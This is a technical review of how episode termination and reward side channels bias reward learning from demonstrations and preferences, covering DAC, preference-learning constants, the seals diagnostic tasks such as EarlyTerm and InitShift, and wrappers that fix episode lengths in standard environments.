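An experiment by Pronovost and colleagues shows that termination can have a strong effect even when the feedback contributes no reward. They fine-tuned an existing policy to need fewer emergency stops while staying close to its original behaviour. In one test they set the reward for interventions to zero but treated each stop as a termination. Because a stop meant losing all later rewards, the policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at the task collapsed.

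They fix this by treating the stop as a truncation, so that it affects the policy only through the reward the algorithm assigns to it. This goes further than DAC's fix, which lets the learner infer from the data whether endings are good or bad.

### The undetermined constant in preference learning

Preference learning has no discriminator, but it has the same difficulty determining the reward's zero point, because a constant c added to every step cancels when segments of equal length are compared. Without discounting, the constant adds cT to the return of an episode of T steps, which can change the ranking of episodes that differ in length. Collecting more equal-length comparisons doesn't fix this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal.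 A learned reward of +1 per step fits every comparison equally well, but the best policy under it never goes to the goal.

Rescaling the learned reward to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, sets the constant, but not necessarily to the right value. In CartPole, the true reward is 1 on every step, so any two segments of equal length have the same total reward. A learned reward that fits these ties perfectly is constant, and rescaling makes it 0 everywhere. The agent then gets no more reward for keeping the pole up than for letting it fall. Christiano and colleagues didn't have this problem, because they had removed variable-length episodes. Knox and colleagues suggest that the undetermined constant may partly explain why fixed horizons became common practice in this field.

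Comparisons can determine the constant if some segments extend past the end of an episode. Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences on a grid delivery task, where an ordinary move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 50. They took three-step segments that ended at the destination, moved the start and end of each one or two steps later, and filled the steps after the destination with an absorbing state whose reward is fixed at 0. The table compares the true reward with a version that adds 2 to every step outside the absorbing state.

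| Segment | Sum under the true reward | Sum with 2 added to each real step |
|---|---|---|
| two moves, then arrival | −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 | 1 + 1 + 52 = 54 |
| one move, arrival, one absorbing step | −1 + 50 + 0 = 49 | 1 + 52 + 0 = 53 |
| arrival, two absorbing steps | 50 + 0 + 0 = 50 | 52 + 0 + 0 = 52 |

The two rewards now predict opposite preferences, so a teacher's answers can distinguish between them. DAC learns r_abs, whereas here it stays at 0 and the data determine the other rewards relative to it. Either way, the learner gets evidence about the difference between r_abs and the other rewards, which determines whether ending the episode is worthwhile. Knox and colleagues report that, without absorbing steps, the usual model did catastrophically badly in their episodic grid worlds with both simulated and human preferences.

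Absorbing steps aren't always enough. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider teachers who judge a segment by how good its decisions are, not by how much reward it contains. An algorithm that assumes the usual Bradley-Terry model then learns to estimate each action's advantage, or how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0, and an agent can use the estimate as a reward without harm if it also gives these actions 0. But if the estimate is slightly too high or too low, the errors add up over an episode.

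They predicted the result from loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In an undiscounted task with deterministic moves, an agent avoids termination if the best loop has a positive total, since it can repeat the loop forever, and seeks termination if every loop has a negative total. In the three-state example, the loop from s₁ to s₂ and back totals 0.693. In 1,080 experiments on 90 small grid worlds, they compared picking the action with the highest learned value with using the learned values as rewards for reinforcement learning. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which was better in 73 of them.

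Adding absorbing steps to the training data moved the best action's estimated advantage closer to 0, but not all the way. According to the paper, an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid termination is frequent even with this remedy. In most of the 1,080 runs it made no difference to performance, so an average over many tasks could easily hide it.

### Do neutral rewards solve the problem?

DAC gives every ending the same absorbing state, whether the agent has succeeded or failed. Jena and colleagues object that this may prevent DAC from distinguishing good endings from bad ones. In the repaired three-state example, all but 1.6 of the expert's return of 97.7 comes from time in the absorbing state, so a wrong move that also led there would earn nearly as much. Jena and colleagues also object that DAC requires changes to the environment, which may not be possible.

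They propose to use the neutral reward without a repair. Under their ideal discriminator, the expert's action earns a reward of R and any other action earns −R. An agent one step from the goal gets R for finishing and −R/(1 + γ) for looping, so it finishes. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than finishing, because the last reward is −R instead of R. The argument assumes that the agent behaves like the expert until its last step, so it doesn't cover the start of training, when Kostrikov and colleagues observed early endings.

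Jena and colleagues tested the rewards on five small grid worlds. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Both end early only if the agent succeeds. The other three can also end early if it fails. GoToDoor has four doors and ends when the agent opens any of them, but only opening the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door always ends the episode. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives success rates, averaged over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

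| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

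The positive reward failed on every task, and episodes under it always ran to the time limit, as expected from survival bias. A constant negative reward solved Empty without any demonstrations, so a perfect score there is not evidence of reward learning. DAC's 0.26 on GoToDoor is about what an agent would score by opening a door at random, which is consistent with the objection about shared absorbing states. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of DAC, with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. The neutral reward did best overall, though its lead over the negative reward is small given only three training runs.

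Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found nearly the opposite on simulated robots. They compared eight formulas on six tasks, with these normalised returns for GAIL with five demonstrations:

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.101 | 0.913 | 1.101 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 0.966 |
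| Negative | 1.104 | 0.887 | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| Neutral | 1.105 | 0.912 | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.324 |

Wang and Li's choice of tasks explains their results more simply than their suggestion that survival bias may be less widespread than other researchers think. Episodes of HalfCheetah and Reacher, a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, always run to the time limit, and there the formula makes almost no difference. Episodes in the other four tasks end early when the robot falls, so a positive reward has the right sign and these tasks can't reveal survival bias. Episodes in the grid worlds of Jena and colleagues end when the agent reaches a goal or makes a mistake, and there the positive reward fails. Together, the two studies support the account of Kostrikov and colleagues, although Wang and Li present their results as conflicting with it.

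Their other formulas show that a reward's sign alone doesn't determine how well it works. The reward e^D is always at least 1, but its normalised return was −0.008 on Ant and 0.243 on Walker2d. Wang and Li suspect that it gives too much reward to behaviour that doesn't resemble the expert's. The reinforcement-learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO, the algorithm used for the table, but very well with TD3. A neutral reward can still be biased, because its sign depends on how well the discriminator is doing at each point in training. The seals benchmark suite includes a pair of tasks, EarlyTerm, for detecting such biases.

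### Later remedies

Some newer imitation algorithms have no separate reward network. They learn a value Q(s, a) for each action and compute the reward it implies, r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). One of them, IQ-Learn, sets V(s′) to 0 after a termination, so it has the same hidden assumption as GAIL. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows that a common form of this method amounts to training with one fixed reward for the expert's steps and another for the learner's, which are +1 and −1 in the simplest setting.

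Because the rewards are fixed, LS-IQ can calculate the absorbing state's value as r_abs/(1 − γ), the shortcut that was unstable in DAC. With γ = 0.99, a learner's step into the absorbing state has a target of −1 in IQ-Learn and −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100 in LS-IQ. In a test where a point had to reach a goal without entering an area that ended the episode, it reached the goal consistently under LS-IQ's rule but not under IQ-Learn's. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the same bias caused IQ-Learn's weak results on Walker2d, Hopper and Atlas, a humanoid robot. LS-IQ also makes several other changes, so its better scores on these robots don't measure the effect of this rule alone. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ, including its treatment of absorbing states, to train drones to navigate by camera.

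LS-IQ also shows how a repair can make a leak more useful to the learner. If the expert never falls, every termination the learner experiences is a fall, and each now carries a penalty 100 times as large as before. This is a good way to train a walking robot, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the algorithm has inferred the reward from the demonstrations.

Other recent work keeps a bias on purpose. For example, *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* uses a reward that is always negative. The reward comes from the imitation algorithm CSIL and depends on an action's probability density under a policy cloned from the expert. This density has no upper limit as the policy becomes more certain, so the algorithm adds a small constant to the policy's variance, calculates the highest reward that can then occur, and subtracts it from every reward. In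 a task that can also end in failure, the always-negative reward would bring back termination bias.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses an automated search to choose the reward formula. A language model combines pairs of existing formulas into new ones, and the search keeps those whose trained policies best match the expert's behaviour. The test environments include Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, where an agent that falls early can't match an expert that keeps running. If a search uses environments like these, it can favour a formula just because the sign of its rewards encourages the robot to stay upright. Testing the winning formula on tasks that end on success would show whether the search had favoured it for this reason.

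## The seals diagnostic tasks

A benchmark whose episodes end on success can expose survival bias, and one whose episodes end on failure can expose termination bias. On a simulated robot, however, a low score can have many other causes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a set of very small tasks, most of which test for a single fault or ability. These tasks are one half of seals, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications. The other half contains modified versions of standard environments such as the MuJoCo robots.

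### Small tasks as unit tests

Freire and colleagues compare their tasks to unit tests, which are short checks of single parts of a program. A unit test is less realistic than a run of the whole program, but it is fast, and a failure shows which part is broken. A low score on Humanoid could come from the discriminator, the reward formula, the reinforcement-learning algorithm or a badly chosen setting, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A large task can also hide a fault completely, as Hopper does when survival bias raises the score.

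The paper gives three rules for designing such tasks. The first, isolation, is that each task should test one thing, either an ability (such as ignoring noise) or the absence of a known fault (such as termination bias).

Parsimony means that a task should be as simple as possible. Simple tasks run quickly, so researchers can repeat them enough times to tell a real difference from chance. They also suit more algorithms, because some older methods need a complete list of the environment's states and can't run on a robot simulator.

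The third rule, coverage, applies to the suite as a whole. The suite should test for a broad range of abilities and faults, so that an algorithm that passes every task can be expected to do well on ordinary tasks.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives similar advice for reinforcement learning in general. It recommends starting with a very simple environment where the researcher is highly confident of the outcome, then moving on to established benchmarks.

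Freire and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, three implementations of GAIL, two of AIRL, the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues, and two older algorithms for inferring rewards from demonstrations. They ran each algorithm 15 times with different random seeds, for 500,000 steps per run. The algorithms that learn from demonstrations received as many expert steps as training steps, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain their failures. For preference learning, a simulated teacher compared segments of behaviour using the true reward. The researchers did not tune the algorithms and left most settings at their defaults. They report returns normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

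### RiskyPath and the price of luck

RiskyPath tests whether an algorithm can handle an environment that involves chance. It has four states, and an episode lasts five steps. From the start state, s₀, a safe action leads to s₁, and from there the agent can move to the goal, s₂. A risky action leads from s₀ straight to s₂ half the time and to s₃ the other half. Once in s₂ or s₃, the agent stays there. The true reward is 0 in s₀ and s₁, 1 in s₂ and −100 in s₃.

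If each step earns the reward of the state the agent is in, the safe path has a return of 3. The risky action has a return of 4 when it succeeds and −400 when it fails, which averages −198.

The task targets maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2008 on which many later algorithms build. It assumes that the expert follows a path τ with a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's return. This works when every action has a certain outcome. To use it in an environment with chance, one might simply multiply by the probability T of each outcome:

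p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ) + Σ log T(s′|s, a))

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same example to explain the error. The formula subtracts a fixed amount from the return of a lucky outcome. For the successful shortcut, that amount is log 2, or about 0.69, which leaves 3.31, compared with 3 for the safe path. The model therefore makes the successful shortcut about 1.4 times as likely as the safe path. If every reward were ten times as large, it would be about 11,000 times as likely. In reality, no policy can make the risky action succeed more than half the time, but the model gives almost no weight to the failures that must come with the successes.

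A later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, averages over outcomes that the agent can't control. It did well on RiskyPath and the original version did poorly, as Freire and colleagues expected. The other algorithms avoid the problem because they use individual steps instead of whole paths. The fault was already known, and the example is a simplified form of one in Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the task detects the fault it was designed for.

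The transition table in the paper's appendix sends the agent to s₁ instead of s₃ when the gamble fails, which would remove the risk. Anyone rebuilding the task should follow the main text.

### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

EarlyTerm adapts the three-state example of Kostrikov and colleagues to test for survival and termination bias. The agent moves from the first state to the second, where it can go back or end the episode. Episodes last at most ten steps. In EarlyTerm+, the true reward is +1 on every step, so the best policy is to keep going. In EarlyTerm−, the true reward is −1 on every step, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible.

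The table shows the scores that follow from these rules. A random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average.

| Policy | Return in EarlyTerm+ | Normalised | Return in EarlyTerm− | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continues for all ten steps | 10 | 1 | −10 | −3.27 |
| acts at random | 3.875 | 0 | −3.875 | 0 |
| ends the episode at the first chance | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1 |

A constant reward with the right sign gets a perfect score on either task, but an algorithm with a fixed bias can't do well on both. (Freire and colleagues cut off negative scores in EarlyTerm− at −1 to keep them on a similar scale to the other tasks.)

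The GAIL implementations in the imitation library and in Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement-learning library, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third implementation, from code that Justin Fu published, did the reverse. Freire and colleagues conclude that the first two have a reward biased towards survival and that Fu's has one biased towards ending the episode. GAIL's score in a variable-horizon environment can therefore depend on which implementation a researcher uses.

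Preference learning's results varied widely between seeds on both tasks. Some runs matched the expert, and others did no better than random. The implementation compares segments of equal length and ignores termination. As in CartPole, every step has the same true reward, so these comparisons contain no information and the learned reward keeps its random initial values. The runs that matched the expert had started with a reward of the right sign, and a researcher who made only one run could have mistaken this for learning.

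### InitShift

An algorithm can also fail because its learner starts somewhere that the expert never went. InitShift reduces this problem to a tree with seven states. The root, s₀, branches left to s₁ and right to s₂. From s₁ the agent can go left to s₃ or right to s₄, and from s₂ it can go left to s₅ or right to s₆. Only the last four states have rewards:

| State | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
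| True reward | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

The expert starts at the root and always moves right twice, ending at s₆. The learner starts at s₁, so it can reach only s₃ and s₄. It should go left, but the demonstrations never visit s₃ or s₄ and contain no left moves.

Algorithms that learn from demonstrations failed on InitShift. Those whose learned reward depends on the action did worse than random, because they tended to give a higher reward for going right, which is what the expert always did. Those whose learned reward depends only on the state scored closer to random. Preference learning was the only method tested that succeeded. Its teacher compares the learner's own behaviour, which includes visits to both s₃ and s₄, so the answers reveal which state is better.

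No algorithm could work out from these demonstrations whether s₃ or s₄ is better, so the failures don't indicate a bug. The task instead compares two kinds of feedback. The more useful finding is that some algorithms did worse than random. When the demonstrations didn't show which state was better, these algorithms applied one of the expert's habits where it was wrong.

The success of preference learning also doesn't show that its learned reward would work from a new starting point, because it received feedback from the same starting point where it was tested. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, lists the robustness of learned rewards to new initial states and dynamics among the properties it doesn't explore in depth.

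### The other six tasks

NoisyObs, Branching, Parabola and LargestSum each test a basic ability. ProcGoal and Sort, like InitShift, test whether the algorithm can generalise to situations it hasn't seen. The table gives the default settings.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | walk from a corner of a 5 × 5 grid to the centre and stay there, with 20 random numbers added to its two coordinates | ignoring irrelevant inputs |
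| Branching | make ten correct choices in a row between two options, where any mistake leads to a dead end | exploration |
| Parabola | follow a random parabola for 20 steps by moving up or down by any amount | continuous actions |
| LargestSum | look at 50 numbers and choose the half with the larger sum | many inputs |
| ProcGoal | walk to a goal ten moves away from a random position on a large grid | unfamiliar positions |
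| Sort | sort four random numbers by swapping them | a rule that depends on comparisons |

ProcGoal is a very simple task that still requires generalisation. It has 20,201 possible starting positions with 40 possible goals for each, or about 808,000 combinations. In 500,000 steps, an agent completes fewer than 17,000 episodes of 30 steps, so it starts from at most about 2% of these combinations.

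Behavioural cloning tended either to come close to the expert, as on NoisyObs, LargestSum and ProcGoal, or to do no better than random, as on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues suggest that reward learning generalises better because it favours goal-directed behaviour. That doesn't explain ProcGoal, where cloning did better than most reward-learning algorithms although the task requires generalisation. They add that ProcGoal may have been easier for cloning because positions and moves on a grid are discrete. Another possible explanation for cloning's failures is that its errors compound. In Parabola, for example, a wrong move shifts the agent's height for the rest of the episode unless a later move corrects it.

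Most reward-learning algorithms fell short of the expert on LargestSum, which suggests that they have trouble with many inputs. Some of them failed because they learn a reward that depends only on the state. The true reward depends on which half the agent chooses, so they can't represent it, however much data they have.

Sort is a less clean test of reward learning because even an agent trained with PPO on the true reward fell short of the expert's level in some runs. A reward-learning algorithm could therefore do badly on Sort because of its reinforcement-learning part, even if it learned a good reward. Preference learning with a reward that depends only on the state scored highest among the algorithms under test.

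Implementations also differed on tasks where termination plays no part. The version of GAIL in imitation beat the Stable Baselines version on every task. On Parabola, imitation's AIRL came close to the expert, while Fu's did worse than random. On ProcGoal, however, Fu's did better than the imitation version whose reward depends on the action. Because the researchers used default settings, they can't tell how much of each difference comes from the code and how much from settings that suit one task better than another. This doubt applies less to the EarlyTerm results, since poor tuning alone would not readily explain why one implementation succeeds exactly where another fails.

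### Three changes to preference learning

Preference learning scored lower on Branching than the algorithms that learn from demonstrations. An imitator only has to copy the ten correct choices from an expert's recording, while a preference learner has to find the whole sequence before the teacher can prefer it. A random policy succeeds once in 1,024 episodes, or about 49 times in a full run of 500,000 steps. The paper notes that the agent has to reach the goal several times before the learned reward changes much.

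Freire and colleagues think that the method also makes exploration harder as it goes along. The process they describe has four steps.

1. The agent happens to reach a good state that it has never visited.
2. The learned reward for this state is arbitrary, because no comparison has involved it, and is probably lower than the reward for a fairly good state the agent already knows.
3. Training teaches the agent to avoid the new state.
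4. The teacher compares only the agent's own behaviour, so the state stops appearing in queries and the error remains.

An experiment on NoisyObs is consistent with this account. It used preference learning on a larger grid for three million steps with 24 seeds, and varied the number of random inputs from 5 to 500. As the noise increased, the best runs got worse, but results varied less from run to run. The average was higher with 50 random inputs than with either 5 or 500. The paper suggests that some noise keeps the agent from settling on one behaviour too early, while more noise makes the true reward harder to recover.

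They then tried three ways to make the queries more varied, and tested each with 15 seeds.

**Slower policy updates** come from lowering the policy's learning rate, which keeps the agent acting partly at random for longer. This raised the score on Branching only modestly.

**ε-greedy queries** make about one in ten actions random (ε = 0.1) in the behaviour that the teacher compares. This was the most reliable change. Returns were similar to or substantially higher than the original's on every task, with clear gains on Branching and LargestSum.

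**An exploration bonus** rewards the agent for states and actions that have rarely appeared in the teacher's queries, even if the agent has visited them often. It also improved results on Branching and LargestSum, but did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal. Freire and colleagues suspect that the agent kept exploring in these last two tasks instead of pursuing the goal because they have so many states.

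All three changes also improved the scores on NoisyObs. The explanation for the gain on Branching does not apply to LargestSum, because a LargestSum episode is a single choice, with no path to discover. The researchers think more random choices helped on LargestSum by giving the teacher a better balance of right and wrong answers to compare.

The results for the exploration bonus are the best argument for separate tasks. The bonus raised the score on Branching and lowered it on ProcGoal. In a single score on a large benchmark, these effects could have cancelled out, and the researcher might have concluded that the bonus did nothing. Separate scores show that it increases exploration, sometimes too much.

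But the experiment doesn't establish that ε-greedy queries are a good choice in general. The researchers found the weakness and chose the best remedy on the same small tasks, and did not test the modified algorithm on a larger one. A random action does little harm on a grid, where the agent can usually step back, but a walking robot might fall if one in ten of its actions were random.

### Does passing predict success on larger tasks?

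The coverage rule assumes that an algorithm that passes the whole suite will do well elsewhere. The paper doesn't test this assumption, which would require ranking the algorithms by their results on the small tasks and comparing that ranking with one from larger environments.

A later experiment suggests that small tasks can miss faults that appear in larger ones. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a preference learner on the seals version of Half-Cheetah and varied how much it practised between queries, up to a total of eight million steps. More practice improved the agent but worsened the learned reward, in that new agents trained on that reward from scratch earned less true reward. Extra practice had no such effect in the researchers' own small grid world.

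McKinney and colleagues offer a possible reason. On a small grid, the agent either finds the best policy for its learned reward or explores so little that learning fails, so the gradual decline they saw in Half-Cheetah is unlikely. If they are right, the simplicity that makes a diagnostic task fast and easy to interpret can also prevent some faults from appearing.

A failure on these tasks is therefore more informative than a pass. An algorithm that does worse than random on EarlyTerm− has a defect that can distort its score in any variable-horizon environment, however well it performs on a robot. Passing only rules out the particular faults that the tasks cover.

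### Later use

The tasks remain part of the software. seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* page lists all nine, with two versions of EarlyTerm and separate training and test versions of InitShift. According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, version 0.1.4 added CliffWorld and an environment with random transitions, both from the imitation library. A tutorial for the library uses CliffWorld to teach maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and compares the learned reward directly with the true one.

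Even so, adoption seems to have been limited. Gleave and colleagues' 2022 benchmark results for imitation used environments that were common in earlier work. In June 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the seals repository with 46 stars (users' bookmarks) and seven copies. The code had last changed in September 2023, and its developers still described the project as an early beta.

*Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) introduces a similar test, Labyrinth, which uses a configurable maze. The maze can hide part of the view, include a key and a door, or have an icy floor, but only one of these at a time, so researchers can study each separately. A built-in solver finds every path from the start to the goal.

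*A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) counted 66 environments in the imitation learning literature, but six of them made up more than 80% of all uses. Four of the six (Walker2d, Hopper, CartPole and MountainCar) have variable horizons in their standard versions. The other two are HalfCheetah and a simulated robot arm.

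## Removing reward information from standard environments

The other half of seals consists of repaired versions of standard environments, which the developers call "renovated" environments. According to the seals user guide, a renovated environment should have no side channels that carry information about the reward, such as episode boundaries or a score in the observation, and its observations should include everything needed to compute the reward.

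### What the two rules change

Removing side channels makes a test stricter, but the test is fairer if the observation also includes everything the reward depends on, because a learner can't infer a reward from information it doesn't have. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the true reward depends on how far the robot moves forward at each step, but the standard observation leaves out the robot's horizontal position. That observation has 17 numbers in the version documented on Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page. Gymnasium omits the position because a policy without it is more likely to run the same way everywhere, which is a sensible reason in ordinary reinforcement learning. In reward learning, however, the teacher then judges a quantity that the learner can't compute exactly. The observation does include the robot's velocity at the end of each step, but this only approximates the distance covered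 during the step.

Setting `exclude_current_positions_from_observation=False` in the standard code adds the position back to the observation, which brings Half-Cheetah's to 18 numbers. A humanoid robot moves in two horizontal directions, so its observation gains two numbers, for a total of 350 according to Gymnasium.

With the extra coordinate, a discriminator may learn to reward being far to the right instead of running fast, because an expert's recording includes positions that a beginner never reaches. That reward would still move the robot in the correct direction, so the mistake might not show in the score.

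Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem with their human teachers. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, but a person watching a video can't see torques, so the researchers removed this penalty from the true reward instead of trying to display it.

The table lists the renovated environments by group. It combines HumanCompatibleAI's project description, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, with the project's release notes and development records.

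| Standard environments | Change to episodes | Change to observations |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, MountainCar | fixed length | must show everything the reward depends on |
| MuJoCo robots, such as Half-Cheetah | no information from episode endings | must show everything the reward depends on, including position |
| Atari games | fixed length | score masked in seven games and visible in most others |

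A function in the code looks up the time limit of a standard environment, so a renovated version can keep the usual length. Counting the steps is still worthwhile before relying on an environment's name. An old copy of the project's issue list, Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests*, shows a report titled "Variable Horizon in seals/CartPole" as open.

There are three common ways to give every episode the same length. They differ in what the learner sees after a failure and in how they affect the true reward.

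### Replacing termination with a penalty

Christiano and colleagues replaced termination with a penalty in their robot tasks, so the simulation keeps running after a fall. The learner observes the robot lying on the ground, and no signal marks when the episode would have ended.

This method leaks the least reward information of the three, but it changes the task. The training data now include many steps with a fallen robot, and getting up may become a useful skill. The researcher also has to choose the size of the penalty. Because the true reward is different, the scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard environment.

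When the teachers are people, a robot is penalized for falling only if they apply the penalty. Contractors were told to judge the Ant robot first on standing upright, with speed to the right as a tiebreaker. For Hopper, they were told to judge movement to the right first, with height as the tiebreaker. The two robots therefore had quite different penalties for falling, although the simulated teacher used a true reward with a built-in penalty for both.

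### Holding the agent in an absorbing state

A wrapper is code that changes what passes between the environment and the agent. The seals source code contains one called `AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper`.

1. While the episode is running, it passes everything through unchanged.
2. When the environment reports an ending, it passes on the last observation and reward, but tells the agent that the episode is continuing.
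3. From the next step on, it ignores the agent's actions and returns the same observation and the same reward every time, until an outer time limit stops the episode.

According to seals' *Utilities* page, the repeated reward is 0 and the repeated observation is the final one by default. A reward of 0 preserves the true return, so a CartPole policy that drops the pole at step 20 still has a return of 20, and a MountainCar policy that reaches the top at step 110 still has a return of −110. However, the learner needs feedback to find out whether the repeated observation is good or bad.

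Repeating the final observation also keeps different endings distinguishable. For example, the observation repeated after a spacecraft lands differs from the one repeated after it crashes. This avoids the problem that Jena and colleagues saw in DAC, which uses the same absorbing state for all endings.

A user can choose a fixed observation instead, such as a row of zeros. In CartPole, four zeros also describe a motionless cart at the centre of the track with the pole exactly upright. A learned reward that depends only on the observation would then be the same for failure and perfect balance, and the wrapper adds no indicator like DAC's to distinguish them.

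A time limit inside the wrapper can also cause trouble. When HumanCompatibleAI moved seals to Gymnasium in 2023, it made the wrapper absorb after truncation as well as termination. If CartPole's 500-step limit is inside the wrapper and a longer limit is outside it, the environment freezes after 500 steps even if the policy is still balancing the pole. The policy earns 0 from then on, just like one that dropped the pole. To avoid this, the only time limit should be outside the wrapper.

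### A fair test can still be easy

In a CartPole environment converted with this wrapper to 500-step episodes, a constant learned reward no longer gives the agent any reason to balance the pole. This removes the termination leak in its original form.

But the task is still very easy to infer. A beginner that drops the pole at step 20 spends the remaining 480 steps, or 96% of the episode, receiving a frozen observation in which the pole leans too far. The environment can show this because its observation limits, which the Farama Foundation lists as 24 degrees and 4.8 units, are twice the values at which an episode ends. A good expert's recordings never contain such an observation, so a discriminator can separate the expert from the beginner by this feature alone. To infer the task, a preference learner needs little more than a few answers in which the teacher prefers a segment from before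 the fall to one from after it.

A learned reward of 1 before the fall and 0 afterwards is essentially the true reward, and the test is fair in the sense that an agent that succeeds with it has learned from feedback. But the true reward takes only two values, and the wrapper marks the boundary between them by freezing the observation, so the learner doesn't have to discover that the limit is 12 degrees. If the environment used a penalty instead of an absorbing state, the observations would show no break when the pole passed 12 degrees, and the learner would have to locate the limit from the teacher's answers.

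MountainCar, the example in the wrapper's documentation, has the reverse pattern. If an expert reaches the top at step 110, the last 90 of the 200 recorded steps show the same observation. Nearly half of the demonstration then shows only the goal, although the agent still has to work out how to get there.

Success on a converted CartPole is therefore mainly a check that an algorithm works at all. It can't show whether the algorithm could infer a reward with more than one distinction.

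### Hiding the ending and starting again

For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues reset each game when it ended but didn't signal to the agent that the game had ended or that a life was lost. To the agent, training looked like one continuous episode. Standard Atari preprocessing instead treats each lost life as the end of an episode, which gives the learner even more endings to learn from.

Hiding the end of an episode also removes its effect on the return. In CartPole, the true reward is +1 per step, so an agent that drops the pole and immediately gets a new one loses no reward. Every policy has a return of 500 over 500 steps, so none is better than another. In MountainCar, every policy would have a return of −200.

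This explains why Christiano and colleagues also changed the true reward in Atari. When a simulated teacher gave the feedback, they replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong. They don't explain the exception, but in Pong the agent already loses a point whenever it misses the ball, so a penalty for the end of the game would probably add little. Human teachers instead had a written rule that a clip showing the agent dying is "definitely bad", while a clip that begins after a death counts as average play.

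seals implements this method as `AutoResetWrapper`. By default, the wrapper discards the final observation and returns the first observation of the next game in its place. The agent sees a sudden jump, for example from the end of a level to the beginning.

PavelCz (2022), in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper*, pointed out that this jump can leak information to a learned reward, especially if the true reward comes at the end of an episode. His example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs to a coin. The screen jumps back to the start on the same step that earns the reward, so a network could learn to reward the jump and ignore the coin.

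He solved this by adding one step between episodes. The agent first sees the true final observation. It then takes an action that has no effect, receives a fixed reward and sees the start of the next episode. The jump is still visible, but it now occurs on a step whose reward never depends on the task.

A reviewer wasn't sure that this was much better, because both versions contain a transition that doesn't exist in the real environment, in which an action appears to move the agent back to a random starting position. The reviewer also objected to a fixed reward of 0, which may be unsuitable when other rewards are negative. PavelCz acknowledged these problems and suggested treating the wrapped environment as different from the original. He also made the fixed reward adjustable. The developers accepted the new mode but kept the old one as the default so that existing programs would behave as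 before. Users have to select the version that leaks less information themselves.

The table compares the methods in a 500-step CartPole. The "careless" policy drops the pole after 20 steps whenever it has a new one.

| Method | What the learner sees after the fall | True return, careless policy | True return, perfect policy | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | the fallen pole, still moving | depends on the penalty | 500 | very little |
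| Absorbing state | one observation, repeated | 20 | 500 | the frozen observation marks the limit |
| Reset, final observation discarded | a new upright pole | 500 | 500 | the jump marks the limit |
| Reset, extra step with reward 0 | the fallen pole once, then a new upright pole | 477 | 500 | the jump, on a step with a fixed reward |

The careless policy loses 23 points from the extra step, one for each reset. A difference this small would be hard to see in a benchmark score, so the automatic reset needs a separate penalty in either mode.

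### Scores and lives on the screen

Atari games also show the reward on screen, in the form of the score. The reward network of Christiano and colleagues received the same stacks of four consecutive frames as the policy, so it could have detected changes in the score. A network that learns to reward changing digits can produce a high return without learning which events in the game bring points. They therefore blacked out the score area in all seven of their Atari games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro, which are both closely related to the score.

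A lives counter also needs to be masked, particularly when the researcher has hidden the loss of a life from the agent, because the counter would reveal it. T-REX (Brown and colleagues, 2019), which learns rewards from ranked demonstrations of Atari games, masks both the score and the lives.

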